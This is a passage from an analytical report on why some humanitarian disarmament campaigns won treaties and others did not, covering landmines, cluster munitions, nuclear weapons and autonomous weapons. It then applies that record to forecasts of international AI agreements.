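| Explosive weapons | About 2024 | 87 | Endorsed a political declaration | No treaty |
| Nuclear weapons | December 2016 | 113 | Voted to hold negotiations in 2017 | 6 months |
| Depleted uranium | By 2009 | 141 | Voted for more research | No treaty |
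| Arms trade | December 2006 | 153 | Voted to study a treaty | 76 months |
| Autonomous weapons | October 2026 | 163 | Voted to urge negotiations in the CCW | Mandate refused in November |
| Small arms | October 2026 | 178 | Voted for a resolution on the illicit trade | No treaty |

The three smallest counts all came before treaties that took fifteen months or less. Of the three largest, only the arms trade vote has led to a treaty, and that took more than six years. A treaty quickly followed only one large count, the nuclear vote.

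The landmine and cluster munition treaty processes also each began with only about ten to sixteen more supporting governments than the failed CCW attempt before them. In May 1996 more than 40 states wanted to ban landmines, but the CCW review ended without a ban. Five months later about 50 wanted one, and Canada announced its treaty process. On cluster munitions, 30 states failed to get a CCW mandate in November 2006, and 46 launched the Oslo Process three months later. The change of forum therefore probably mattered more than the extra support.

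The number of supporters a campaign needs depends on the forum, and the CCW requires the most. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states midway through the conference in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the CCW's membership at 128, so support from more than three quarters of the parties was not enough to secure a treaty mandate.

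Two General Assembly votes on nuclear weapons, twenty years apart, had almost the same number of votes in favour, but only the second led to a treaty. On 10 December 1996 the Assembly voted 114 to 31, with 27 abstentions, to ask the Conference on Disarmament to negotiate a ban on the use of nuclear weapons (United Nations, 1996). It had made the same request before. The Conference, a Geneva body that includes the nuclear powers and decides by consensus, never began such talks. In December 2016, 113 states voted for a conference that could adopt a treaty by majority, and they had one in just over six months. The votes are not exactly alike, since the 1996 text covered only use and the UN had fewer members then, but only the second sent the issue to a body that the nuclear powers could not block.

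### What each count measures

The landmine campaign produced four different counts of government support in fourteen months. About 50 governments backed a ban in October 1996. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* gives a count of 48 for those that agreed to the Ottawa Declaration. In December 1996, 155 states voted for a General Assembly resolution urging a ban. In June 1997, 97 signed the Brussels Declaration, which committed them to negotiate on a particular draft, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

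The resolution was the easiest of these to support. It had 115 co-sponsors, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, and no state voted against it. Ten states abstained, including China, Russia, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and both Koreas. The United States had promoted a resolution for a worldwide ban, but its officials told reporters in Ottawa that they were "not prepared to set a date" (the Los Angeles Times' *Canada to Sponsor Global Ban on Land Mines by 2000*). The United States never joined the treaty.

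Most General Assembly resolutions only make recommendations, so how much a vote signals depends on what the text asks for. The 1996 landmine resolution urged states to pursue an agreement, and the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons urged the CCW to negotiate one. The 2016 nuclear resolution set up a conference with dates, so governments that voted for it knew that talks would follow. IPPNW's *UN votes to negotiate nuclear weapons ban* (2026), an activist's account, describes how ICAN's lobbyists in New York sought votes for that resolution by dividing the UN's members among themselves by alphabet and region, then seeking a meeting with each delegate. Vote counts therefore partly measure how much a campaign has lobbied.

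Signed statements usually reveal more than votes, but the conditions in them matter. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a statement on autonomous weapons for 42 states, saying they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). It did not commit them to negotiate anywhere else. In the Oslo Declaration of 2007, by contrast, states "commit themselves" to concluding a binding treaty by 2008, whether or not the CCW agreed.

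Campaigners' own tallies are the hardest to interpret. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but JURIST describes the same states as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Opinion polls are even further from a government commitment. Løvold reports that a survey by Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 per cent of British respondents wanted one. The British government did not join the 50 states that called that month for a strict negotiating mandate.

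The most informative count is probably the number of states that have promised to negotiate by a set date, in a process where no state has a veto. But a government must first write such a promise and ask others to sign it, so this count is only available once there is a sponsor.

### Sponsors and their deadlines

Four groups of governments have tried to turn a campaign's demand into treaty talks with a date attached.

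| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Canada | Norway | Six governments | Seven governments |
| Went public | October 1996 | November 2006 | October 2016 | October 2026 |
| Months after launch | 48 | 36 | 114 | 162 |
| Deadline | Signing in December 1997 | Treaty by the end of 2008 | Conference in 2017 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
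| Forum | Its own conferences | Its own conferences | General Assembly | CCW |
| One state could block | No | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Treaty in 11 months | Treaty in 18 months | Treaty in 8 months | Proposal failed in a month |

Canada and Norway each acted alone at first and staked their reputations on a deadline. Canada also wanted the landmine ban in effect by 2000. In February 2007, Norway's foreign minister explained his haste on cluster bombs by saying the landmine treaty had shown that waiting for the major powers would take too long. "We have given ourselves a strict deadline," he said, according to the news report *46 nations push for cluster bomb treaty*.

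The nuclear case fits the pattern less well. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the effort, but none of them offered to host the talks, and the General Assembly set the date. Measured instead from Austria's pledge of December 2014, which had no deadline, the treaty took 31 months.

Three of the seven governments behind the autonomous weapons proposal, Austria, Ireland and Mexico, had also been in the leading groups on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The seven proposed a deadline as tight as Canada's, but in a forum where Russia and the United States could block it. Deadlines in consensus forums have a mixed record. The CCW finished its protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war on time. But its talks on cluster munitions failed in 2011, the two arms trade conferences failed in 2012 and 2013, and the 2026 target for autonomous weapons passed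 without a treaty.

In all three cases where a sponsor government set a deadline outside a consensus forum, a treaty followed within about two years. None of the four unfinished campaigns has had such a sponsor. Ireland came closest, on explosive weapons, but it sought a political declaration, not a treaty. Campaigns on blinding lasers and the arms trade won treaties without such a sponsor, so its absence doesn't rule out a treaty.

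A looser definition would count any government that led an effort, in any forum. Sweden would then qualify on lasers and Britain on the arms trade, so all five successful campaigns would have had a sponsor. But Ireland and the seven governments on autonomous weapons would also qualify, so two of the four failures would have had one too. Under the strict definition, none of the failures had a sponsor, but neither did the successful campaigns on lasers and the arms trade.

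With only three cases, all successful, the 95% interval for the success rate extends down to 44%, calculated with the same formula as for the base rate. If the sponsors had chosen three different campaigns at random from the nine, all three would have been successful ones about one time in eight.

### Why the sponsor signal comes late

Few of those at the October 1996 Ottawa conference expected Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, to call for a landmine treaty, according to Mines Action Canada's *Canada made history*. He did so after the governments there had failed to agree on a date for a ban. Norway, which sponsored the cluster munitions treaty, announced its process on the last day of a failed review conference.

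Three years after they began, only one of the campaigns, cluster munitions, had a sponsor government with a plan for separate talks, and Norway had come forward only that month. The landmine, nuclear, arms trade and laser efforts did not yet have such a sponsor, and at that point they looked much like the campaigns that have failed.

The nine campaigns have run for a combined 118 years. For about three of those years, a sponsor had a deadline outside a consensus forum, and three treaties followed. In the other 115 years there were two treaties. The record therefore suggests that a text is probably close once a sponsor has appeared. But only three sponsors appeared in those 115 years, or about a one in forty chance in any given year. For a young campaign, the useful forecast is when a sponsor will appear, and this signal does not help predict that.

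Some of the difference between those rates must come from sponsors choosing a moment when they expect to succeed. That cannot be the whole explanation for Canada, since the people closest to the process thought success uncertain. But Canada risked little militarily. Its troops had last laid landmines in the Korean War, according to the Los Angeles Times. Similarly, Norway had already suspended its use of cluster munitions.

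Earlier signs that a sponsor is coming would be more useful, but the obvious candidates appeared in failed campaigns as well as successful ones. National bans came before Canada's and Norway's announcements, but Belgium's ban on uranium weapons took effect in 2009 and no sponsor has followed. All three sponsors came forward after a failure in a consensus forum, but efforts on incendiary weapons and anti-vehicle mines also failed that way and no sponsor emerged.

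A campaign's response to its first failure may be a more informative signal. After the 2021 review conference, World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* noted that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns had each left the CCW after one failed attempt, whereas the killer robots campaign had stayed for two review cycles. It has now stayed for a third. The article's first explanation was the pandemic, which disrupted meetings in 2020 and 2021, but that cannot explain why the campaign stayed after 2016 or why no government offered another forum in November 2026.

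Leaving the CCW is not obviously the right choice for every weapon. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) advised the campaign to stay in the CCW, challenge its consensus rule and press for a majority vote, which nobody has yet managed.

### Incidents that drew attention

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that wars and other dramatic events explain when campaigns begin, but such events could still explain when they succeed.

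Cluster munitions are the best case for treating incidents as an early signal. The war in Lebanon ended in August 2006, and by November Norway had announced its treaty process. Swissinfo's *Ban on cluster munitions moves one step closer* illustrated its report on the Oslo meeting with Israel's use of the weapon in Lebanon the year before. The war also produced the field evidence against self-destructing submunitions.

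Armies had used cluster munitions in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq in the seven years before the 2006 war in Lebanon, and none of those wars led to talks on a ban. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2007) said the weapons had been killing and injuring civilians for 40 years. Belgium banned them and Norway suspended their use in the first half of 2006, before the fighting in Lebanon started, so the war did not create the first supporters of a ban. It probably brought the treaty forward, because three months later Norway had many willing governments that it might otherwise have had to wait for.

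The other four treaties had no comparable event:

- **Landmines.** The harm was constant rather than sudden. Estimates at the time put it at about 26,000 people killed or injured a year.
- **Blinding lasers.** There were almost no victims. Campaigners relied on people's existing fear of blindness. Rosert and Sauer add that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1989 to avoid dangerous military activities, including the use of such lasers.
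- **Nuclear weapons.** No state had used one in war since 1945.
- **Arms trade.** Control Arms had casualties from many conflicts to point to, but no single event that preceded the mandate of 2009.

Severe harm has also failed to produce treaties. Explosive weapons killed or injured roughly 25,000 civilians a year between 2013 and 2023. The 1996 estimate for landmines was similar, although it included soldiers and both figures are rough. A treaty banned landmines within five years of the coalition's founding, but only a political declaration covers explosive weapons. The use of white phosphorus over Gaza in 2023 did not lead states to reopen the protocol on incendiary weapons.

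Rutherford argued from the landmine case that the more attention NGOs draw to an issue, the sooner states deal with it. The comparison with explosive weapons and the protocol on blinding lasers both count against this as a general rule. Most of the work on the laser protocol took place before the public had heard of the weapon.

### A prediction about autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons allow a test of the incident theory because Horowitz and Macdonald made a prediction in advance. In *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (2017), they compared the campaign against these weapons with the one against landmines and gave three reasons to expect more difficulty. Governments did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, there were no casualties to shock the public, and armies might come to want these weapons badly, whereas most major armies had come to see landmines as dispensable by the 1990s.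 Horowitz and Macdonald thought the last reason was potentially the most important.

They were right that a treaty would be hard to reach, and military demand, the reason they ranked highest, has since grown. Another of their reasons, the absence of casualties, has weakened because armies have begun to use autonomous weapons. The CCW parties still refused a mandate, which suggests that the absence of casualties was not the main obstacle.

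Autonomous weapons are an imperfect test, because their use in battle has not given campaigners anything like the submunitions left in Lebanese fields. Rosert and Sauer had expected this problem. Landmines and blinding lasers cause characteristic injuries, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a person is flying, and it causes the same wounds. Even after a massacre, it might be hard to prove that the weapon was autonomous. The case therefore shows that battlefield use alone is not enough to produce binding law, but leaves open what effect a well-documented atrocity would have.

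### Why nine cases cannot separate the causes

The table records each signal as yes or no. A large endorsement count means at least 100 states were on record when states agreed to treaty talks or refused them or, if nobody proposed talks, in a prominent UN vote. A sponsor is a government that set a deadline for binding law outside a consensus forum. An incident is a specific event after the campaign began that brought the weapon to governments' attention.

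| Campaign | Large count | Sponsor | Incident | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cluster munitions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Arms trade | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | No | Use, but no single event | No |
| Explosive weapons | No | No | Many wars, none decisive | No |
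| Depleted uranium | Yes | No | No | No |
| Small arms | Yes | No | No | No |

Nine campaigns are too few to show which of these signals, if any, causes treaties. The rows for the arms trade, depleted uranium and small arms are identical except for the result, so something outside the table must explain why only the arms trade campaign succeeded. The blinding lasers campaign had none of the signals but also succeeded. The cluster munitions campaign had a sponsor and an incident within four months of each other. No other case had the two together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

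Other differences between the campaigns could matter as much. Armies valued some of the weapons far more than others, and the political climate also changed. Rutherford reports that a Canadian official who worked on the landmine treaty said negotiators had few distractions because there was little else on the arms control agenda in those years. Later campaigns competed with one another for diplomats' time.

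Hindsight is a further problem because anyone who knows how the nine campaigns ended can find a feature that the winners shared, and with so few cases some feature will fit by chance. The definition of a sponsor used here comes from the landmine and cluster munition treaties, so their fit with it is not evidence. Norway also deliberately copied Canada's method, so the two cases are not independent. Of the three, only the nuclear case offers a partly separate test, and its sponsors fit the definition only loosely.

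Comparisons that include only successes have a related weakness. Rosert and Sauer studied the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, found that both had most of the advantages scholars associate with success, and concluded that the autonomous weapons campaign lacked several of them. Their comparison included no failed campaign, so they could not check whether failed campaigns had those advantages too.

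Predictions made in advance are better evidence, and three concern the campaign against autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Macdonald were doubtful about it in 2017, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen noted in 2019 that it had no willing sponsor, and Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 that its strategy was unlikely to work. All of them have been right so far. But each listed several obstacles, so a correct forecast does not show which one mattered. Most campaigns also have no treaty at that age, so a pessimistic forecast was likely to be right.

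The sponsor signal can still be tested in the same way, as long as its definition stays fixed. If a government offers to host talks on autonomous weapons with a deadline and no veto, the earlier cases suggest a treaty text within about a year and a half. A missed deadline would be the signal's first false alarm. If the CCW instead agrees on a binding protocol by the end of 2028 without any such offer, the signal will have missed three of six treaties.

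## Great-power opposition and whom the treaties bind

Five of the nine campaigns produced a treaty, but the protocol on blinding lasers is the only one that the United States, Russia and China have all joined. None of the three has joined the bans on landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. The table gives the year in which each great power became bound. It also includes the protocol on explosive remnants of war, which is not one of the nine cases.

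| Treaty | Adopted | How | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | CCW consensus | 2009 | 1999 | 1998 |
| Landmines | 1997 | Stand-alone process | No | No | No |
| Explosive remnants of war | 2003 | CCW consensus | 2009 | 2008 | 2010 |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | Stand-alone process | No | No | No |
| Arms trade | 2013 | General Assembly vote | Signed in 2013, later refused to ratify | No | 2020 |
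| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | Vote at a UN conference | No | No | No |

### Where opposition stops a treaty

Great-power opposition has stopped proposals only in consensus forums. In the CCW, it stopped a mandate on cluster munitions and the American proposal on anti-vehicle mines in 2006, and a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons in November 2026. It also helped end the first arms trade conference without a treaty in 2012. Similar opposition did not prevent the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons once talks left the consensus forum.

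Part of this pattern follows from the rules. Sponsors usually move talks elsewhere only after an opponent has blocked them, so the new treaty starts without that opponent. The rules do not determine whether the great powers join later, once most other governments belong to the treaty. So far they have joined none of the three bans, although the landmine treaty is 29 years old and the cluster munition treaty is 18.

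China is the only great power that changed its position late and joined one of these treaties. It joined the Arms Trade Treaty after abstaining in the vote on it rather than voting against it. The United States moved away from that treaty.

The United States, Russia and China do not act as a bloc. China was not among the five governments that voted against the October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons, and JURIST attributes the outcome in Geneva the next month to American and Russian opposition. A proposal in a consensus forum therefore has to satisfy each of the three separately. Smaller states can also block a proposal, as Iran, North Korea and Syria did at the second arms trade conference.

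### Why the landmine model may not fit autonomous weapons

The consensus rule explains how two governments could refuse a mandate on autonomous weapons, but not why thirteen years of campaigning had failed to change their minds, as the campaign on blinding lasers changed Washington's. Rosert and Sauer offer an explanation in a 2020 article. Drawing on earlier research, they listed what successful campaigns do, grouped the list by how campaigners present the issue, which actors they win over and which institution they use, and compared three campaigns on each point.

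| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Issue:** the harm | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | No typical injury |
| **Issue:** the legal argument | Unnecessary suffering of soldiers | Cannot tell civilians from soldiers | Cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and lacks human control |
| **Issue:** the thing to ban | A recognisable weapon | A recognisable weapon | A function that many weapons could have |
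| **Actors:** campaigners | The ICRC, later Human Rights Watch | More than 1,000 NGOs, and the ICRC | 160 NGOs in 66 countries |
| **Actors:** leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| **Institution** | CCW | CCW, then separate talks with voting | CCW, with a mandate only to discuss |

The three campaigns had fairly similar actors. All had experienced organisations behind them and supplied governments with expertise. Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign on autonomous weapons had gone wrong mainly by reusing the older campaigns' arguments and route to a treaty.

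The older campaigns targeted specific kinds of weapons, but armies can add autonomy to almost any weapon, use it for some tasks and not others, and vary its degree, so it is hard to say which weapons a ban would cover. It is also hard to stigmatize a weapon without a clear line between what is acceptable and what is not. The name "killer robots" attracted the press, but it also made the subject sound like science fiction, and opponents could call the talks premature.

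The legal argument against autonomous weapons was also less secure than the one against landmines. A landmine will never be able to tell a child from a soldier, but software might improve until an autonomous weapon can do so as well as a remotely operated one. A campaign based on indiscriminate killing would then lose its argument. The principle that humans must keep meaningful control over weapons does not have this weakness, but it was not yet a binding rule that campaigners could accuse governments of breaking.

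Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign was not ready to leave the CCW. Only 30 governments supported a ban. Most were from the global South, and Austria was the only EU member. Norway and Canada, which had led the earlier processes, had stayed relatively quiet. Rosert and Sauer cite a theory that about a third of all states, including influential ones, must accept a new norm before the rest begin to follow quickly.

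They recommended that campaigners argue from human dignity, because handing a machine the decision to kill is objectionable however accurate the machine is. They favored a duty to keep human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They also wanted the CCW to decide by majority vote, which they argued was possible because the convention's text does not strictly require consensus.

### What happened by November 2026

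The campaign still has no treaty, so the overall forecast has held, but the events of 2026 support only some of the reasons given for that forecast.

Earlier arguments about what counts as an autonomous weapon may well have delayed the campaign by years, but they did not decide the outcome. More than 70 governments were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, and the wording Russia rejected on the last night in Geneva concerned whether to make law at all.

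Campaigners had also followed much of the advice on substance by asking for a duty to keep meaningful human control. That may have helped win over more governments, but it did not change the position of the United States or Russia. Russia replied that existing law already covers these weapons, which is the kind of answer Rosert and Sauer expected a legal argument to receive.

Support has passed the threshold in the theory they cite, which is a third of the UN's 193 members, or about 64. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments that supported or were open to binding rules, including France and Germany. The theory concerns how norms spread over years, so it may be too early to call it wrong. Within the CCW, though, binding rules need the support of every party.

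Rosert and Sauer look right about leadership, since no government has yet offered to host talks outside the CCW. Their account of cluster munitions suggests that a willing host matters more than the number of supporting states. Only 25 states backed the declaration Sweden presented at the end of the 2006 review conference, but Norway went ahead with the Oslo meeting despite fears that too few would accept its invitation.

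The advice to seek a majority vote remains untested. Russia blocked even the agenda in November and would presumably resist any change to how the CCW makes decisions.

Rosert and Sauer's conclusion gives little weight to how much armies want autonomous weapons. They note that these weapons need fewer people, keep working without a radio link, and attack without waiting for an operator's command, but they don't include these advantages among their reasons for doubting the campaign's strategy. Armies had less reason to want blinding lasers, for which the Pentagon had no requirement, or landmines, which studies in the 1990s had found made little difference to the outcome of wars. Horowitz and Macdonald, who ranked military demand first among the obstacles, explain November 2026 better, because a better argument or a different treaty design would not change that demand.

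### Do the treaties restrain states outside them?

Supporters of a treaty without the great powers usually rely on stigma. They argue that if most governments outlaw a weapon, even a government that has signed nothing has reason not to use it, because its allies would object and its public would be ashamed. Rosert and Sauer, drawing on the political scientist Adam Bower, credit the landmine treaty with a "social power" that induces even non-members to comply.

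The American record on landmines is the best evidence for this. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that after the treaty the United States used anti-personnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and transferred none to other countries until 2024. It also gave more money for clearing mines than any other country. The number of countries making anti-personnel mines fell from more than fifty to about a dozen by the early 2020s.

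It is harder to say how much of the American restraint came from the treaty. The export ban dates from October 1992, five years before the treaty was adopted, so the treaty cannot have caused it. Policy on use has also changed with the presidency. President Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's policy. Commanders may now decide where to use self-deactivating mines, with no geographic limit. If stigma were the main restraint, American policy would probably not follow elections so closely.

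American policy on cluster munitions changed in a similar way. Weeks after the Dublin conference in 2008, the Pentagon promised that from the end of 2018 it would use only models that fail no more than one per cent of the time. The timing suggests that the treaty had some influence on a government that rejected it. But the Pentagon dropped the deadline in 2017. In July 2023 President Biden announced the first of several shipments of cluster munitions to Ukraine, waiving a US law against exporting models with failure rates above one per cent. The shipments went ahead even though Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the ban, distanced themselves from the decision.

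The war in Ukraine has been the hardest test of the argument. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines on a large scale. Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026) records extensive Russian use of cluster munitions continuing into 2026, and the growing use of drones to drop submunitions. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), says that Russia has used anti-personnel mines since 2014 and that their mass use since 2022 has given Russia an "asymmetric advantage".

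Washington then supplied Ukraine with anti-personnel mines too, in two transfers announced in November and December 2024. The Biden administration called them a "limited exception" to its own policy. FCNL's *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* reports that supporters emphasized the mines' self-destruct mechanisms. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that opposes the weapon, says these mechanisms often fail. The government evidently still felt it had to justify the decision, which is some evidence of stigma. The stigma affected how officials described the transfers but did not prevent them.

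Rising casualties are weaker evidence against the treaty than they look, because only casualties from newly laid mines show that the stigma is failing to deter use. Landmines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports the most casualties in Myanmar and Syria. Myanmar had 1,891, in a civil war where the army and its opponents both lay mines. Syria had 1,602, largely because civilians returned to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government.

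Stigma seems to have restrained governments outside the treaties when they had little need for the weapon, but it has not restrained states fighting a large war or a great power arming an ally in one. Its record is therefore a poor guide to how an autonomous weapons treaty would affect armies that want such weapons now.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Members of the landmine treaty have generally complied with it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) counts only a small number of known or alleged violations since 1999, and Global Rift reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Since 2025, however, several governments have decided they no longer want to be bound by the treaty.

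Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, which Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) called unprecedented. That month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a government gives notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

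All five governments cited Russia as their reason for leaving the treaty. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) quotes the defence ministers on rising threats to the NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, wrote on X that his country needed every available means to defend itself and its allies (*Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*, The Brussels Times). Finland said it would still observe humanitarian law and support mine clearance abroad (*Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities*, European Interest). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

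Campaigners reply that mines would not help much. Eleven days before the Baltic states gave notice in June 2025, Human Rights Watch argued that the withdrawals were more about signalling resolve than adding a useful defence, and that the mines might harm the countries' own citizens more than an invader. A joint statement by several campaigns, INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns*, said mines had "limited military utility". MAG, a British charity that clears mines, accepted that the five countries' fears were legitimate but said the harm to civilians outweighed them. It asked the governments to keep observing the ban voluntarily.

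The two sides disagree partly about how much mines slow an army. If mines do little, as the studies of the 1990s found, the five countries have accepted a danger to their own civilians for almost no military benefit. But the border states have a real reason to want mines if Ukraine's foreign ministry is right about the advantage that mass mining gave Russia. Neither side is neutral, since the campaigns exist to defend the ban and a government at war has reason to stress what its enemy gains by ignoring it.

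Other members were divided over how strongly to object. At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns, while others rejected any claim of military usefulness. The final report expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said afterwards that this wording was too weak.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

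Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the operation of the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The other members declared in December that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", so in their view Ukraine is still bound.

There are signs that Ukraine is not complying. Human Rights Watch told a members' meeting in June 2026 that several sources, including the social media accounts of Ukrainian military units, suggested that Ukrainians were making anti-personnel mines and that the armed forces were using them, though the scale was unclear. Ukraine had promised in 2023 to investigate earlier allegations but had published nothing since, and it had not submitted its annual report. Human Rights Watch asked members to hold Ukraine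 to the same standard as anyone else. It was equally critical of the "massive use" of mines by Russia and Myanmar, which have not broken the treaty because they never joined it.

The Ukrainian case shows that members of a humanitarian treaty can do little when one of them ignores it in wartime. They can investigate and criticise, but they cannot enforce the ban, and many of them support Ukraine's defence. The problem is worse because Russia is not a member, so neighbours that fear a Russian attack could be the only side without the weapon. Norway is the only NATO member bordering Russia that is still in the treaty.

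So far the exits have not spread beyond Russia's neighbours. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026). The treaty now has 162 members, two fewer than at the start of 2025. Zambia's ambassador, who holds its presidency, said Lebanon's decision showed that the stigma "endures and continues to grow". Growth is hard to reconcile with five departures. But Lebanon is a useful counterexample to the idea that a threatened country cannot accept the ban, because less than two years earlier it had fought a war with Israel, a much stronger neighbour outside the treaty.

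## What the record implies for forecasts of international AI agreements

On the nine-case calculation, a campaign launched in 2025 has about a 22% chance of a treaty by 2030 and a 44% chance by 2035. Only one campaign in nine won a treaty that all the great powers later joined. Their participation matters more for AI than for most weapons because the United States and China lead its development. A forecaster using these figures first has to decide what counts as an AI agreement, since governments have already adopted one binding AI treaty.

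### What kind of agreement

A general framework commits governments to broad principles for using and regulating AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted one in May 2024, about two years after its negotiating committee first met. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention requires the states that join to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or limit how capable a system may be. It enters into force once five states, at least three of them Council members, have ratified it. China and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

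The United Nations has a forum for discussing AI governance but no mandate to negotiate an agreement. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to advise it. The Dialogue's sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, concluded that no international institution had yet made substantial progress on governing AI. It warned that consensus talks at the UN tend to produce only what the least willing state will accept.

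Red lines are narrower, since each forbids one use or behaviour, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, governments had not done so.

The most demanding proposals would limit the training of the most capable AI systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that sets a compute threshold. Developers that use more computation than this to train a model would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. This remains a proposal by researchers.

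Legislators and the heads of AI labs have mostly asked for national laws. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and a government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law. A July open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies came closer to an international proposal by asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development.

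### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China took less than a week to agree on a way to warn each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, in a discussion that left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but used the term AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

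Little is public about how the channel would work. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

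Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was. The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days earlier his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

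On 20 November Bessent described a more specific understanding, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The same day in Geneva, American delegates were resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The US government evidently finds a spoken understanding with China easier to accept than a treaty. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding on decisions to use nuclear weapons, and it did not lead to a treaty.

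| Kind of agreement | Furthest step by December 2026 | Legal force | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| General framework | Council of Europe convention, adopted 2024 | Binds states that ratify | US signed, China outside |
| Red lines | Understanding on human involvement in major military operations | None | Both |
| Limit on frontier development | Research proposals, and a dialogue due to discuss assessing models | None | Both in the dialogue |

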